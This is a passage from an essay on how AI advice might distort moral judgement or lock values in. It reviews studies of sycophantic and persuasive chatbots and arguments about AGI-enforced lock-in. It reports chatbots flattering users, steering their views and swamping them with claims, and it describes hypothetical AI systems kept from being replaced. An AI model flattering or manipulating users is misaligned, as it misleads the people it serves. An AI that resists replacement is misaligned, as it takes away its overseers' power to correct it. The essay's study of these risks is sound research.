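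Two weeks later, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97. Teng and colleagues write that the effect had strengthened, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ reliably from those straight after the conversation. They also give two figures for the stricter effect at two weeks, 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the results. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down, but people who give a high rating once tend to give a lower one next time anyway, because their ratings vary a little from day to day. The researchers checked for this and found that high ratings in the comparison rounds, which involved no persuasion, held steady during the session but had fallen two weeks later. Some of the lasting leniency could therefore have occurred without the chatbot.

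The experiment measured moral views but not moral doubt. Teng and colleagues asked about confidence only in an earlier pilot with 42 other people, which they used to choose the scenarios. For the eight scenarios they chose, average confidence ranged from about 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Participants in the main experiment were probably quite unsure too, so the paper's conclusion that the chatbot changed their core values is a stretch. They had thirteen seconds to give their first rating, so the chatbot may have changed opinions they had formed only minutes earlier. Their views on how much the wrongdoer deserved punishment changed much less consistently.

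Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot. But it suggests that people can't reliably judge from their impressions of an adviser whether it is trying to persuade them.

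### Why the shift isn't an improvement

Suppose one participant rates the teacher with the ruler at 3 and another rates him at 7. The chatbot stresses the harm to the student with the first and the pressures on the teacher with the second, and they end up at 4 and 6. If the right rating is 7 or higher, the first participant has improved by as much as the second has got worse. If the right rating is 5, both have improved, but only by luck, because the rule moves everyone towards the middle of the scale whatever the scenario.

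The chatbot chose which considerations to emphasise based on the participant's rating rather than the teacher's conduct, so each participant got a slanted sample, even if every consideration it raised was relevant. A participant who started at 3 and one who started at 7 could both leave feeling that they had thought the matter through.

They would also disagree less, with the gap between them down from 4 points to 2. If many people used a chatbot like this one, their growing agreement would be evidence about its instructions, but very little evidence about whether idealised reflection converges. Someone who saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that reflection was bringing people together.

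The straight line that He and colleagues fitted to language models' reasoning can describe the pattern. Among the 26 participants, ratings that started at 3.19 rose by 1.25 points and ratings that started at 7.49 fell by 0.39, so

β1 = (−0.39 − 1.25) / (7.49 − 3.19) ≈ −0.38.

For each extra point in a scenario's initial rating, the rating moved about 0.38 points further down (β1 ≈ −0.38). Honest discussion should leave β1 close to 0, unless people's first ratings were too extreme. A chatbot that encourages whatever people already think would tend to make β1 positive, and ordinary chatbots behave much more like this.

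### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o said that it was not wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

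*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026; preprint 2025) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, about 800 people each imagined being at fault in a dispute and read one reply, which either approved of what they had done or criticised it. Those who read the approving reply rated themselves as more "in the right" than those who read the critical one, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make things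 better, by 1.45 and 1.03 points.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues measured these effects right after the conversation, so we don't know how long they lasted.

A rating of how much someone feels "in the right" combines their moral view with their confidence in it. Suppose a man who missed his sister's wedding moves from 4 to 5. He might have thought that he and his sister were equally at fault, and now think he was mostly justified. Or he might have thought all along that he was probably justified, and become surer. The ratings can't distinguish these cases. They do show that the two groups judged themselves differently after different replies, and in the first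 two experiments that judgement was about someone most Reddit users had already found at fault.

The study also had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took a neutral reply as approval, so they compared approving replies only with critical ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, rather than from the flattering one making them sure. Both possibilities matter for the woman, because a superintelligence could unfairly lower her confidence by criticising her or raise it by praising her.

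People rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective, fair or honest. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply affected their judgement of themselves just as much. A warning label on moral advice might therefore make people more sceptical of the adviser without reducing the advice's influence on their views.

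Longer studies have begun, though they don't yet measure moral views. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 people in total, of how sycophantic AI affects people's closest relationships. One of the studies lasted three weeks. When participants could choose between reply styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

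### Can a chatbot make people less sure?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made their views more moderate and made them less certain.

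The agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting facts from one side. Their compliments made the conversation more enjoyable but did not explain the change in views. Removing all flattery from a chatbot's tone could therefore leave most of the problem in place if the chatbot still chose its facts to suit the user.

The disagreeable chatbots made people less extreme and less certain, but that doesn't necessarily make them a healthy alternative. They opposed whatever view a person arrived with, much as Teng and colleagues' chatbot did, so an abolitionist who talked to one might have become less sure that slavery was wrong. Political questions also mix values with facts, and a person can be rightly certain of either. To show that people had become better calibrated, the researchers would have needed questions with known answers.

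The participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they consistently chose to talk to the agreeable ones. Other researchers had not yet reviewed the work when PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reported on it. But Cheng and colleagues, who used different people and different questions, also found that people called flattering chatbots objective.

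In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths that was not about ethics, people tried to find a hidden rule about numbers. Few of those who used an ordinary chatbot found it, yet that group's confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.24). Because the task had a right answer, the researchers could tell that most of this extra confidence was mistaken.

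In 2024, researchers reported that talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, some of the same researchers reported that AI can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. If AI can persuade people of both true and false claims about facts, where they can in principle look up the evidence, there is no reason to expect it to persuade them only towards the truth in ethics.

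### Winning by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how much a persuasive AI can move people compared with a skilled human. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a written conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly gave each participant an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, for comparison, a chatbot that talked about something unrelated to politics.

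The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose their topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points further than the comparison conversation did, while the AI systems moved people about 13 points. Some debaters came back for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they showed no reliable improvement.

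When the researchers limited an AI to messages as short and slow as those of coached human debaters, it lost its advantage over them. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with the limit and about 37 without it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and people could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

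This matters for the woman, who might judge her weeks of conversation by how much she felt she had learned. An honest superintelligence would not give her false claims, but it could give her far more true ones than she could weigh, and the sheer number might sway her. She would need time to argue back. Slowing the conversation down could help, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested only whether this made the AI less persuasive, not whether it improved people's judgement.

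The changes mostly faded. When 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Teng and colleagues followed up after only two weeks, so this result suggests their word "lasting" was premature, though policy opinions may fade at a different rate from judgements about teachers and rulers.

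The fourth experiment measured something closer to moral behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The experiment shows that people gave more on one occasion, which many people would call an improvement, but not that their moral views changed. They may have believed all along that they ought to give.

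Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and donations, not moral doubt. A scale of agreement doesn't measure confidence, so someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a policy may be less sure than before, because she has gone from mild opposition to near indifference.

### How good is the reasoning on offer?

AI's influence on people's moral views would be less worrying if its moral reasoning were excellent. The MoReBench benchmark tests this reasoning by giving models moral dilemmas and scoring their answers against rubrics, written by philosophers, that list the points a good analysis should cover. Even the strongest models scored surprisingly poorly on open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this result underestimates the models, because they wrote essays that were graded against the philosophers' lists.

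Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics written by three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, whereas the same models' open-ended answers scored between 68.2% and 71.9%. Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that the points should be general. After they rewrote these rubrics, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

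This is good evidence that the models can identify relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Much smaller models did almost as well on the rubrics, covering between 81.2% and 86.2%, and one of them, Mistral 7B, beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller models' open-ended answers were much worse, scoring between 53.5% and 58.4%. If a small, older model can nearly match the best ones at listing considerations, that task probably doesn't test the hardest part of moral reasoning. A language model also decided which points matched, and it could have given too much credit to long lists of familiar considerations.

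Zhu and Lazar describe several less favourable results from other researchers. In one, irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the answer was fairly clear. Other critics argue that a model can give acceptable answers without understanding why they are acceptable. Zhu and Lazar think the evidence often doesn't justify doubts this strong, but they accept that making a list and reaching a well-organised conclusion are different abilities.

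If the woman asks a current model what she should think about meat, the model may leave out considerations it would have included if she had asked for a list, and she won't know what is missing. She would probably do better to ask first for every consideration on each side and do some of the weighing herself, although the model's phrasing might still sway her.

### From chatbots to a superintelligence

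The systems in these experiments were neither superintelligent nor aligned in the way the woman's adviser is supposed to be. In most cases, the researchers had told them to persuade, flatter or oppose people. An adviser that sincerely wanted to help her reflect would have no such instruction, so the results don't show what it would do.

The conversations were also short. People spent five minutes on a scenario or fifteen on a policy, while the woman spends weeks on a question that affects what she eats every day. The effects of repeated conversations might accumulate, or she might learn to notice the adviser's habits and resist them. We can also learn little about firm convictions from these experiments, since the researchers often chose questions on which people's views had room to change.

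The most serious gap is that no study had an agreed measure of better values. Cheng and colleagues used the majority verdict on Reddit, which is reasonable for judging whether someone was wrong to leave rubbish on a tree. But the majority in a slave-owning society would have approved of slavery, and by that standard a chatbot that opposed it would have seemed to distort people's judgement. Teng and colleagues' scale doesn't specify a right answer. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots encouraged moderate views, which are sometimes wrong.

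Despite these limits, the studies show that systems much weaker than a superintelligence can already move people's moral judgements in either direction within minutes. A more capable system could presumably do at least as much if its aims allowed it, so the woman's change of mind would be weak evidence that she had found a better view. Her satisfaction would be weak evidence too, because people trusted chatbots that flattered them, thought those chatbots were fair, and felt they had learned from false claims. Developers who train an adviser on its users' approval may therefore be training it to reduce doubt whether or not it should.

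Researchers could run a more informative experiment with today's systems. They could ask people for a moral view and how confident they are in it, then randomly choose which side's arguments they hear first, regardless of that view. They could also include factual questions with known answers, to test whether the same conversations make people better calibrated, and ask everyone again a year later. If people's moral conclusions depended heavily on the order of the arguments, their new confidence would be hard to justify, however helpful the conversation had felt.

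## How could help with moral reflection lock values in?

Unjustified confidence does limited harm while people can still lose it. A woman who became certain about the ethics of eating meat for bad reasons might change her mind after reading a good book. Help with moral reflection would lock values in only if it led, through several further steps, to a world where people no longer changed their minds in this way. Some of these steps are psychological, and others depend on technology.

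### From a conclusion to a rule nobody can change

Suppose the woman finishes her conversations with a credence of 0.999 that eating animals is wrong. She now has much less reason to look for objections. Under the rule about expected evidence, her credence that eating them is permissible, which is 0.001, must equal the average of the credences she might have after looking further. If q is the probability that looking further would raise it to at least 0.5, that average is at least 0.5 × q, so

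0.5 × q ≤ 0.001, which means q ≤ 0.002.

She should think there is at most a 1 in 500 chance that any amount of reading would bring her back to even odds, and few people would give up a weekend for that. This reasoning is sound if her 0.999 confidence came from good evidence. But she has the same reason to stop reading if a persuader talked her into that confidence, which is when an objection would help her most.

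Then she commits herself by giving up meat, making friends who have done the same, and campaigning for a ban on livestock farming. If she changed her mind now, she would lose some of those friends. If enough people have had similar conversations, the ban passes. These steps are psychological or political, and people have always been able to reverse such steps, though often slowly. For example, converts lose their faith, parliaments repeal laws, and children disagree with their parents.

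The technical steps begin when AI systems carry out the commitments. Human inspectors who came to doubt the ban would start to ignore violations, weakening the law before anyone repealed it. AI inspectors could keep enforcing it until their instructions changed. Voters could still change those instructions, but they might also have told the AI systems to protect the ban by teaching it to children, keeping arguments for meat away from people who find them upsetting, and stopping anyone from replacing the systems. The ban could then stay in force even if most of the population turned against it.

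AI systems could also enforce a law that people had doubts about, but those people would have a reason to insist on a way to repeal it. The woman, whose confidence is 0.999, may see a way to repeal it only as a danger to animals.

### Is history like cooling glass?

MacAskill thinks periods when values change easily tend to give way to periods when they don't. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. One of his examples is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a time when many philosophies competed. *Short summary of What We Owe the Future* describes how one of them, Confucianism, began as a relatively obscure school, became unexpectedly influential under the Han dynasty, and remained so for over a thousand years. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools, and that technology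 could end that period. Writing let ideas stay influential for thousands of years, and AI might extend that to millions.

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) doubts much of this. MacAskill offers no way to measure how easily a society's values can change, and elsewhere in the book he describes the present as homogeneous. Schliesser also points out that the age of the Hundred Schools was the Warring States period, and its variety of ideas may have owed a lot to the absence of an empire. If so, people who fear rigidity should think about institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse, which Schliesser thinks MacAskill neglects. Technology doesn't always make values more uniform either, since writing preserved old ideas but also led to an explosion of new ones.

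Schliesser also objects on moral grounds. He argues that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in came from conquest, which should make anyone wary of trying to lock values in, and that neither living nor future people have authorized MacAskill's movement to legislate for them.

These are good reasons to doubt that history follows a general pattern of cooling, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on such a pattern. If values used to change because rulers died and empires fell, we can still ask whether AI would remove those causes.

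### What AGI would add

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work that people can, could lock values in. As MacAskill summarises the argument in his 2025 essay for Forethought, past rulers couldn't control the distant future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and couldn't set up institutions that would reliably pursue their goals without them.

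Suppose a government that dominates the world wants to keep a certain constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then makes every military and police robot obey that AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy them all. The AGI may change as it learns, so the government keeps the original and sometimes reloads it to check that later versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

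Schliesser objects that the argument requires most of the great powers to agree to set up such an institution, which would take something close to world peace. But a single dominant country could set one up alone, and a smaller country could do so within its own borders. MacAskill thinks two rivals could also bind themselves with a treaty enforced by their military AIs, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that software is already immortal but often changes its values and decays. The stored original might detect much of this decay if it could understand a world its makers had never seen.

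MacAskill adds that people may be able to choose the values of those who come after them, since most new minds will probably be AIs that somebody designed. A regime that designed its citizens to support it wouldn't need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, parents could end moral progress by making sure their children shared their moral views, since that progress may depend on new generations who see things afresh. If the woman did this, her children wouldn't make up their own minds about meat.

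A group can also start with much less power than this. In MacAskill's example, leaders secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. If, for illustration, they had a 10% chance of failing at each stage, they would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten stages (10,230 years in total) and about a 12% chance of getting through twenty (more than ten million years). A temporary arrangement can therefore be dangerous if the people it empowers also decide what follows it.

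### Taking one answer as final

A superintelligence that works out people's idealised values could lock them in because its builders stopped too soon. Suppose it simulates one course of reflection, finds that people would reject meat, and treats this as humanity's final view. If 70% of reasonable runs would end that way, a single run has a 30% chance of giving the opposite answer, and nobody would know how other runs would have ended. Yudkowsky wanted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to be a first step that could replace itself, but builders who trusted its answer might see no reason to repeat the process.

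Asking again in each generation would help less than it seems. Children raised under the first answer would have learned its view of animals, so an extrapolation from their minds would probably reach the same answer. Something similar can happen within one mind when a person wants to keep a preference. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and also wants to keep wanting this. Later extrapolations could instead start from a record of how people thought before the first one. That would remove the first answer's influence, but would also tie everyone to the starting points of people long dead.

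*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends handing the future to a good process. If nobody could destroy the world with AGI in the meantime, humanity could take as long as it needed to do the science and weigh its options before committing to anything. Somebody would still have to decide when humanity had done enough, and a superintelligence that had made everyone confident about morality could make people think they were ready before they were.

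### Training towards a fixed target

Values can also become fixed because engineers need something to train a system on. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and engineers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. In another, the model revises its own answers to fit a list of written principles. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed target is enough to keep a highly capable and independent system aligned.

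Spizzirri combines three ideas. First, facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Second, some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single scoring rule can represent them all. Third, a system that changes the world also changes what its values mean in that world. Suppose developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it does anything important, and they define consent as an explicit yes. After years of daily use, people trust the assistant so much that they agree to things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets a yes every time, but the developers never had to ask whether a yes counts as consent when the assistant has cultivated the trust behind it.

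Spizzirri argues that specifying values creates the trap only when the specification is closed, so that it no longer changes in response to whatever it governs. Specifying a procedure for finding values instead of the values themselves, as CEV does, wouldn't avoid this in Spizzirri's view, because philosophers also disagree about which procedure to specify. Frequent retraining isn't enough either, because the system works towards a fixed target between updates, and a system that learned continuously could still be learning to meet a fixed objective. Spizzirri would prefer a system whose values form through its dealings with people, so that even its concepts for thinking about values can change, but accepts that nobody knows whether this is achievable.

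The paper is more convincing about how fixed targets go wrong than about whether they become permanent. If developers replace a frozen model every year, society can revise its values each time. A frozen target leads to lock-in only if the system can resist replacement or people no longer want to replace it.

### Asking an AI to guard one's convictions

Some people don't want their values to be open to revision. The woman might ask her assistant to hide articles that defend farming because they upset her, and an AI that aims to do what she wants has an obvious reason to agree. This would only take a good filter. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their beliefs and preferences directly, and that some will use this ability to make their values permanent. To prove his loyalty, a political extremist might give himself an irrevocable preference for his party. Ordinary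 people might face strong social pressure to make themselves abhor whatever views their community condemns.

A show of loyalty is more convincing when it is hard to undo. If everyone in the woman's campaign group has switched on the filter, anyone who leaves hers off looks half-hearted. But a filter she can switch off at home proves little, so the most committed members might tell their AIs to refuse any later request to remove it. The others would then have to do the same or fall under suspicion. Every member might end up with a permanent filter, even if they would all privately prefer that nobody in the group had one. People have long shown their devotion by avoiding sceptics, but they could always start talking to them again.

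Offering help with reflection won't do much for people who ask to be protected from it. But an AI shouldn't refuse every such request. A recovering gambler may sensibly ask it to block betting sites and to ignore his pleas next week. This limits what he can do, but he can still learn anything he likes about gambling. An AI could agree to the limits people request but insist that they review them from time to time, which would also make the limits less useful as proof of loyalty.

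### When people and models learn from each other

People's views could also narrow without anyone wanting it. Developers train language models partly on what people write and prefer, people absorb some of what the models tell them, and developers then train new models on what those people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with evidence.

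In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements with random errors and consults an AI that combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its answers already reflect their beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their exaggerated confidence.

Suppose there are n people, the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of a, and each person gives the AI's a weight of b. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. When one person's confidence rises, the AI counts a of the rise and passes it to all n people, who each count b of that. The AI then hears it back from all of them, so each round trip multiplies the original rise by

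n × a × b.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and the measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements only add up steadily, so errors in the early measurements decide what everyone ends up believing. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. With weights of 0.2, the product is 4, and ten round trips multiply the echo about a million times. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. With a product of 0.9, the group's beliefs approached the truth, but with a product of 1.1, every group settled on a false number.

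They note that people tend to trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows, and that fact-checking, or knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere, could counteract the loop. The model also assumes that there is a true number and that everyone keeps receiving private evidence about it. A moral realist might accept this as a rough picture of ethics. For an anti-realist, the danger would be that people mistake the crowd's opinions, repeated back to them, for their own considered values.

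Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with written opinions, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. It played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read all their opinions and gave them a summary. Another model rated each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on an extreme view, near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But they received no new evidence, and they may have agreed partly because they shared the tendencies of the one model that played every part.

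The researchers looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. It fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. However, the researchers could study three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend turned downward at all three. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

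Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Their measure tracks how varied the concepts in people's messages are, which is only indirectly related to moral belief. If the woman spent a month asking only about farming, the concepts in her messages would become less varied even if she was growing less sure of her view. The study also didn't test an essential part of the loop, which is whether the newer models had learned from people whom the older ones had influenced.

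If the loop is real, it is a problem for Spizzirri's hope of an AI whose values keep developing through its dealings with people. Even if nobody ever finalized a specification of the AI's values, the AI and its users could get stuck in their current values because each took the other's agreement as evidence of being right.

### When people might want lock-in

Most people would be glad if the ban on slavery lasted forever. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving values open can seem morally reckless, since it risks letting a fascist regime take over. But he notes that a fascist could use the same argument against letting liberal democracy return. Both sides need a way to decide how confident they must be before locking values in.

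Let c be someone's credence that a value is right. Let d be the chance that society would lose the value if it was right and people left it open, and r the chance that they would correct it if it was wrong. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, locking the value in is better when c × d is greater than (1 − c) × r, or

c / (1 − c) > r / d.

Suppose r is 90% and d is 5%, so that r/d is 18. Someone who is 99.9% sure that slavery is wrong has odds of 999 to 1, far above the 18 to 1 she needs to favour a permanent ban. The woman's original odds that eating animals is wrong were about 1 to 1. After one run of her reflection, she was 95% sure that it is wrong, which is odds of 19 to 1, so she would narrowly favour a permanent ban on meat. After the other run, she would narrowly favour a permanent right to eat it. An adviser who inflates someone's confidence can therefore also make lock-in look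 reasonable to her.

A ban on slavery has another advantage, which the formula leaves out. It limits what people can do to each other without stopping them from arguing, and it keeps more people free to take part. Slavery can stay illegal without an AI hiding Calhoun's speeches in defense of it.

Refusing every commitment has risks too. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Without them, he thinks, ideologies would compete, and those that were good at building armies and eliminating rivals would suppress the rest. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to impose such rules could itself lock values in, probably much faster than competition would. Both dangers seem real, which is a reason to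 prefer commitments that don't need one powerful enforcer.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows the outcome. Similarly, a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. People who eat meat and people who oppose it might agree now to respect some of each other's wishes whichever side becomes more powerful, but a side that had already won would have little reason to agree.

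### Keeping a way back

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and these took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. If AI were changing society very fast, 20 years might be far too long, so the essay suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

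An expiry date helps only if people can refuse renewal when it arrives. By then, AI systems that the law put in charge may have taught a generation of voters, or the leaders may have used the time to secure their next term.

What a commitment destroys also matters. A country that closes its livestock farms but keeps some animals and the knowledge of how to raise them can reopen the farms later. If its citizens instead edit their minds so that they can never want meat, no vote to reopen the farms will pass, even if the law allows one. Old versions of AI advisers are worth keeping too. The constitutional AGI uses its stored original to prevent change, but people could compare a stored adviser's answers with the current one's to see how far they had moved, and then ask why.

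MacAskill also wants free speech, political experiments and a diversity of cultures. He points out that a dictator never has to hear an opposing view or justify his own. Dissenters also need some power, because free speech doesn't make values revisable if dissenters can never affect what the AI systems enforce. Using several different AIs might help keep views diverse. In Qiu and colleagues' model, if ten AIs each serve ten people and all the weights are 0.2, the product falls from 4 to 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the echo fades. But if people and their AIs trust each other twice as much in these smaller groups, the product is 1.6, and each group can settle on its own false belief. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalised models would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

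AI advisers could help by disagreeing with their users. Forethought would like them to push back where appropriate, as a virtuous person would, and compares this to a president having advisers of good character instead of cronies. Such an adviser might ask the woman whether she would want people to be able to repeal the ban if she turned out to be wrong. But if most leaders consulted copies of the same adviser, they might all come to share its opinions, so people would need to be able to correct it. If each user could do this, the extremist would correct his adviser until it agreed to guard his convictions, and if only the developer could, the developer's values would last.

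### Would a rule against lock-in lock something in?

Suppose the world adopts a rule that nobody may make any value permanent, and a majority later votes to repeal it so that they can make their religion permanent. If the rule allows the repeal, it fails to prevent lock-in. If it doesn't, at least one value can't be revised. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition could count the second case as lock-in, since powerful people would be very unlikely ever to adopt values outside the set that the rule permits.

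The rule also isn't neutral, because people whose faith requires permanent obedience would lose something important to them. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a later post on Crooked Timber, points out that preserving many values to avoid an early lock-in is different from accepting deep and lasting moral disagreement. Someone could support the rule only because she expects everyone to agree with her eventually. A higher-level rule for settling such conflicts wouldn't be neutral either, because, as Spizzirri argues, preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values. Jefferson's principle has a similar difficulty, because if every law expires after 19 years, the law setting that limit does too, and the next generation may not renew it.

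Still, this would be a much smaller lock-in than a permanent ban on meat. Under the rule, people could reach any view about animals, act on it, and change their minds again. They could also make the rule hard but not impossible to repeal. Repeal might require two votes 20 years apart, for example. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments with debaters, the AI's effect on policy opinions had mostly faded when people rated the policies again five to ten months later. A 20-year delay would therefore probably give people time to recover from a wave of persuasion, unless someone kept renewing it. A generation that wanted to fix its faith forever could then do so only if voters 20 years later, who had been free to hear the arguments against it, still agreed. Permanent lock-in would still be possible, but the people who wrote the rule could prevent it only by making the decision for everyone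 who came after them.

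## Should moral decisions be handed to AIs that reflect better than people do?

A rule that keeps values open to revision still relies on people to revise them, and they may do so badly or not at all. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

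He makes two claims, and someone could accept either without the other. One is that a handoff, the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems, would be good if people did it properly. The other is that the AIs in charge should be morally reflective, meaning they consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He contrasts such AIs with ones that would preserve a tidied-up version of what people value today.

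### Why not leave people in charge?

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become wiser, cleverer and much faster than any human government. Developers can aim directly at making AIs virtuous, which evolution did not do with people. He already finds AI models friendlier and more reasonable than most people, although the experiments on flattering chatbots are a reason to be careful about that impression. He also expects very hard decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space or contain new weapons, to come up faster than people can think them through.

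He worries more about moral error. Almost every past society oppressed some group, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and he thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious mistakes. Most sentient creatures are wild animals, for example, and most people have never considered whether their suffering matters. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds, meaning conscious software, because people could make them in enormous numbers. People might neglect them as they have neglected other beings unlike themselves.

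AI advisers could point all this out, but he doubts that people would listen. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, so the woman who gave it up after a few weeks of conversation would be unusual. He adds that people tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the changes left for the AI to recommend would be the ones they most dislike. Letting humans veto a much wiser AI would then be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

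He thinks that if people stay in charge, they might lock in their present values and make today's errors permanent, as if the ancient Egyptians had bound every later society to their values. Copying present values into AIs would have the same effect. If people instead let values drift, he expects those that spread most efficiently to dominate in the long run, whether or not they are good. Either way, human control doesn't guarantee a future that people today would like.

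This is a good reply to anyone who treats human control as the safe default. It is less certain that people would ignore good advice, because nobody has yet received moral advice from a superintelligence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, an AI got people to give more to charity after one conversation. A superintelligence might easily persuade people to act on its advice, and the danger would then be that they followed it too readily.

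### Three worlds and two guesses

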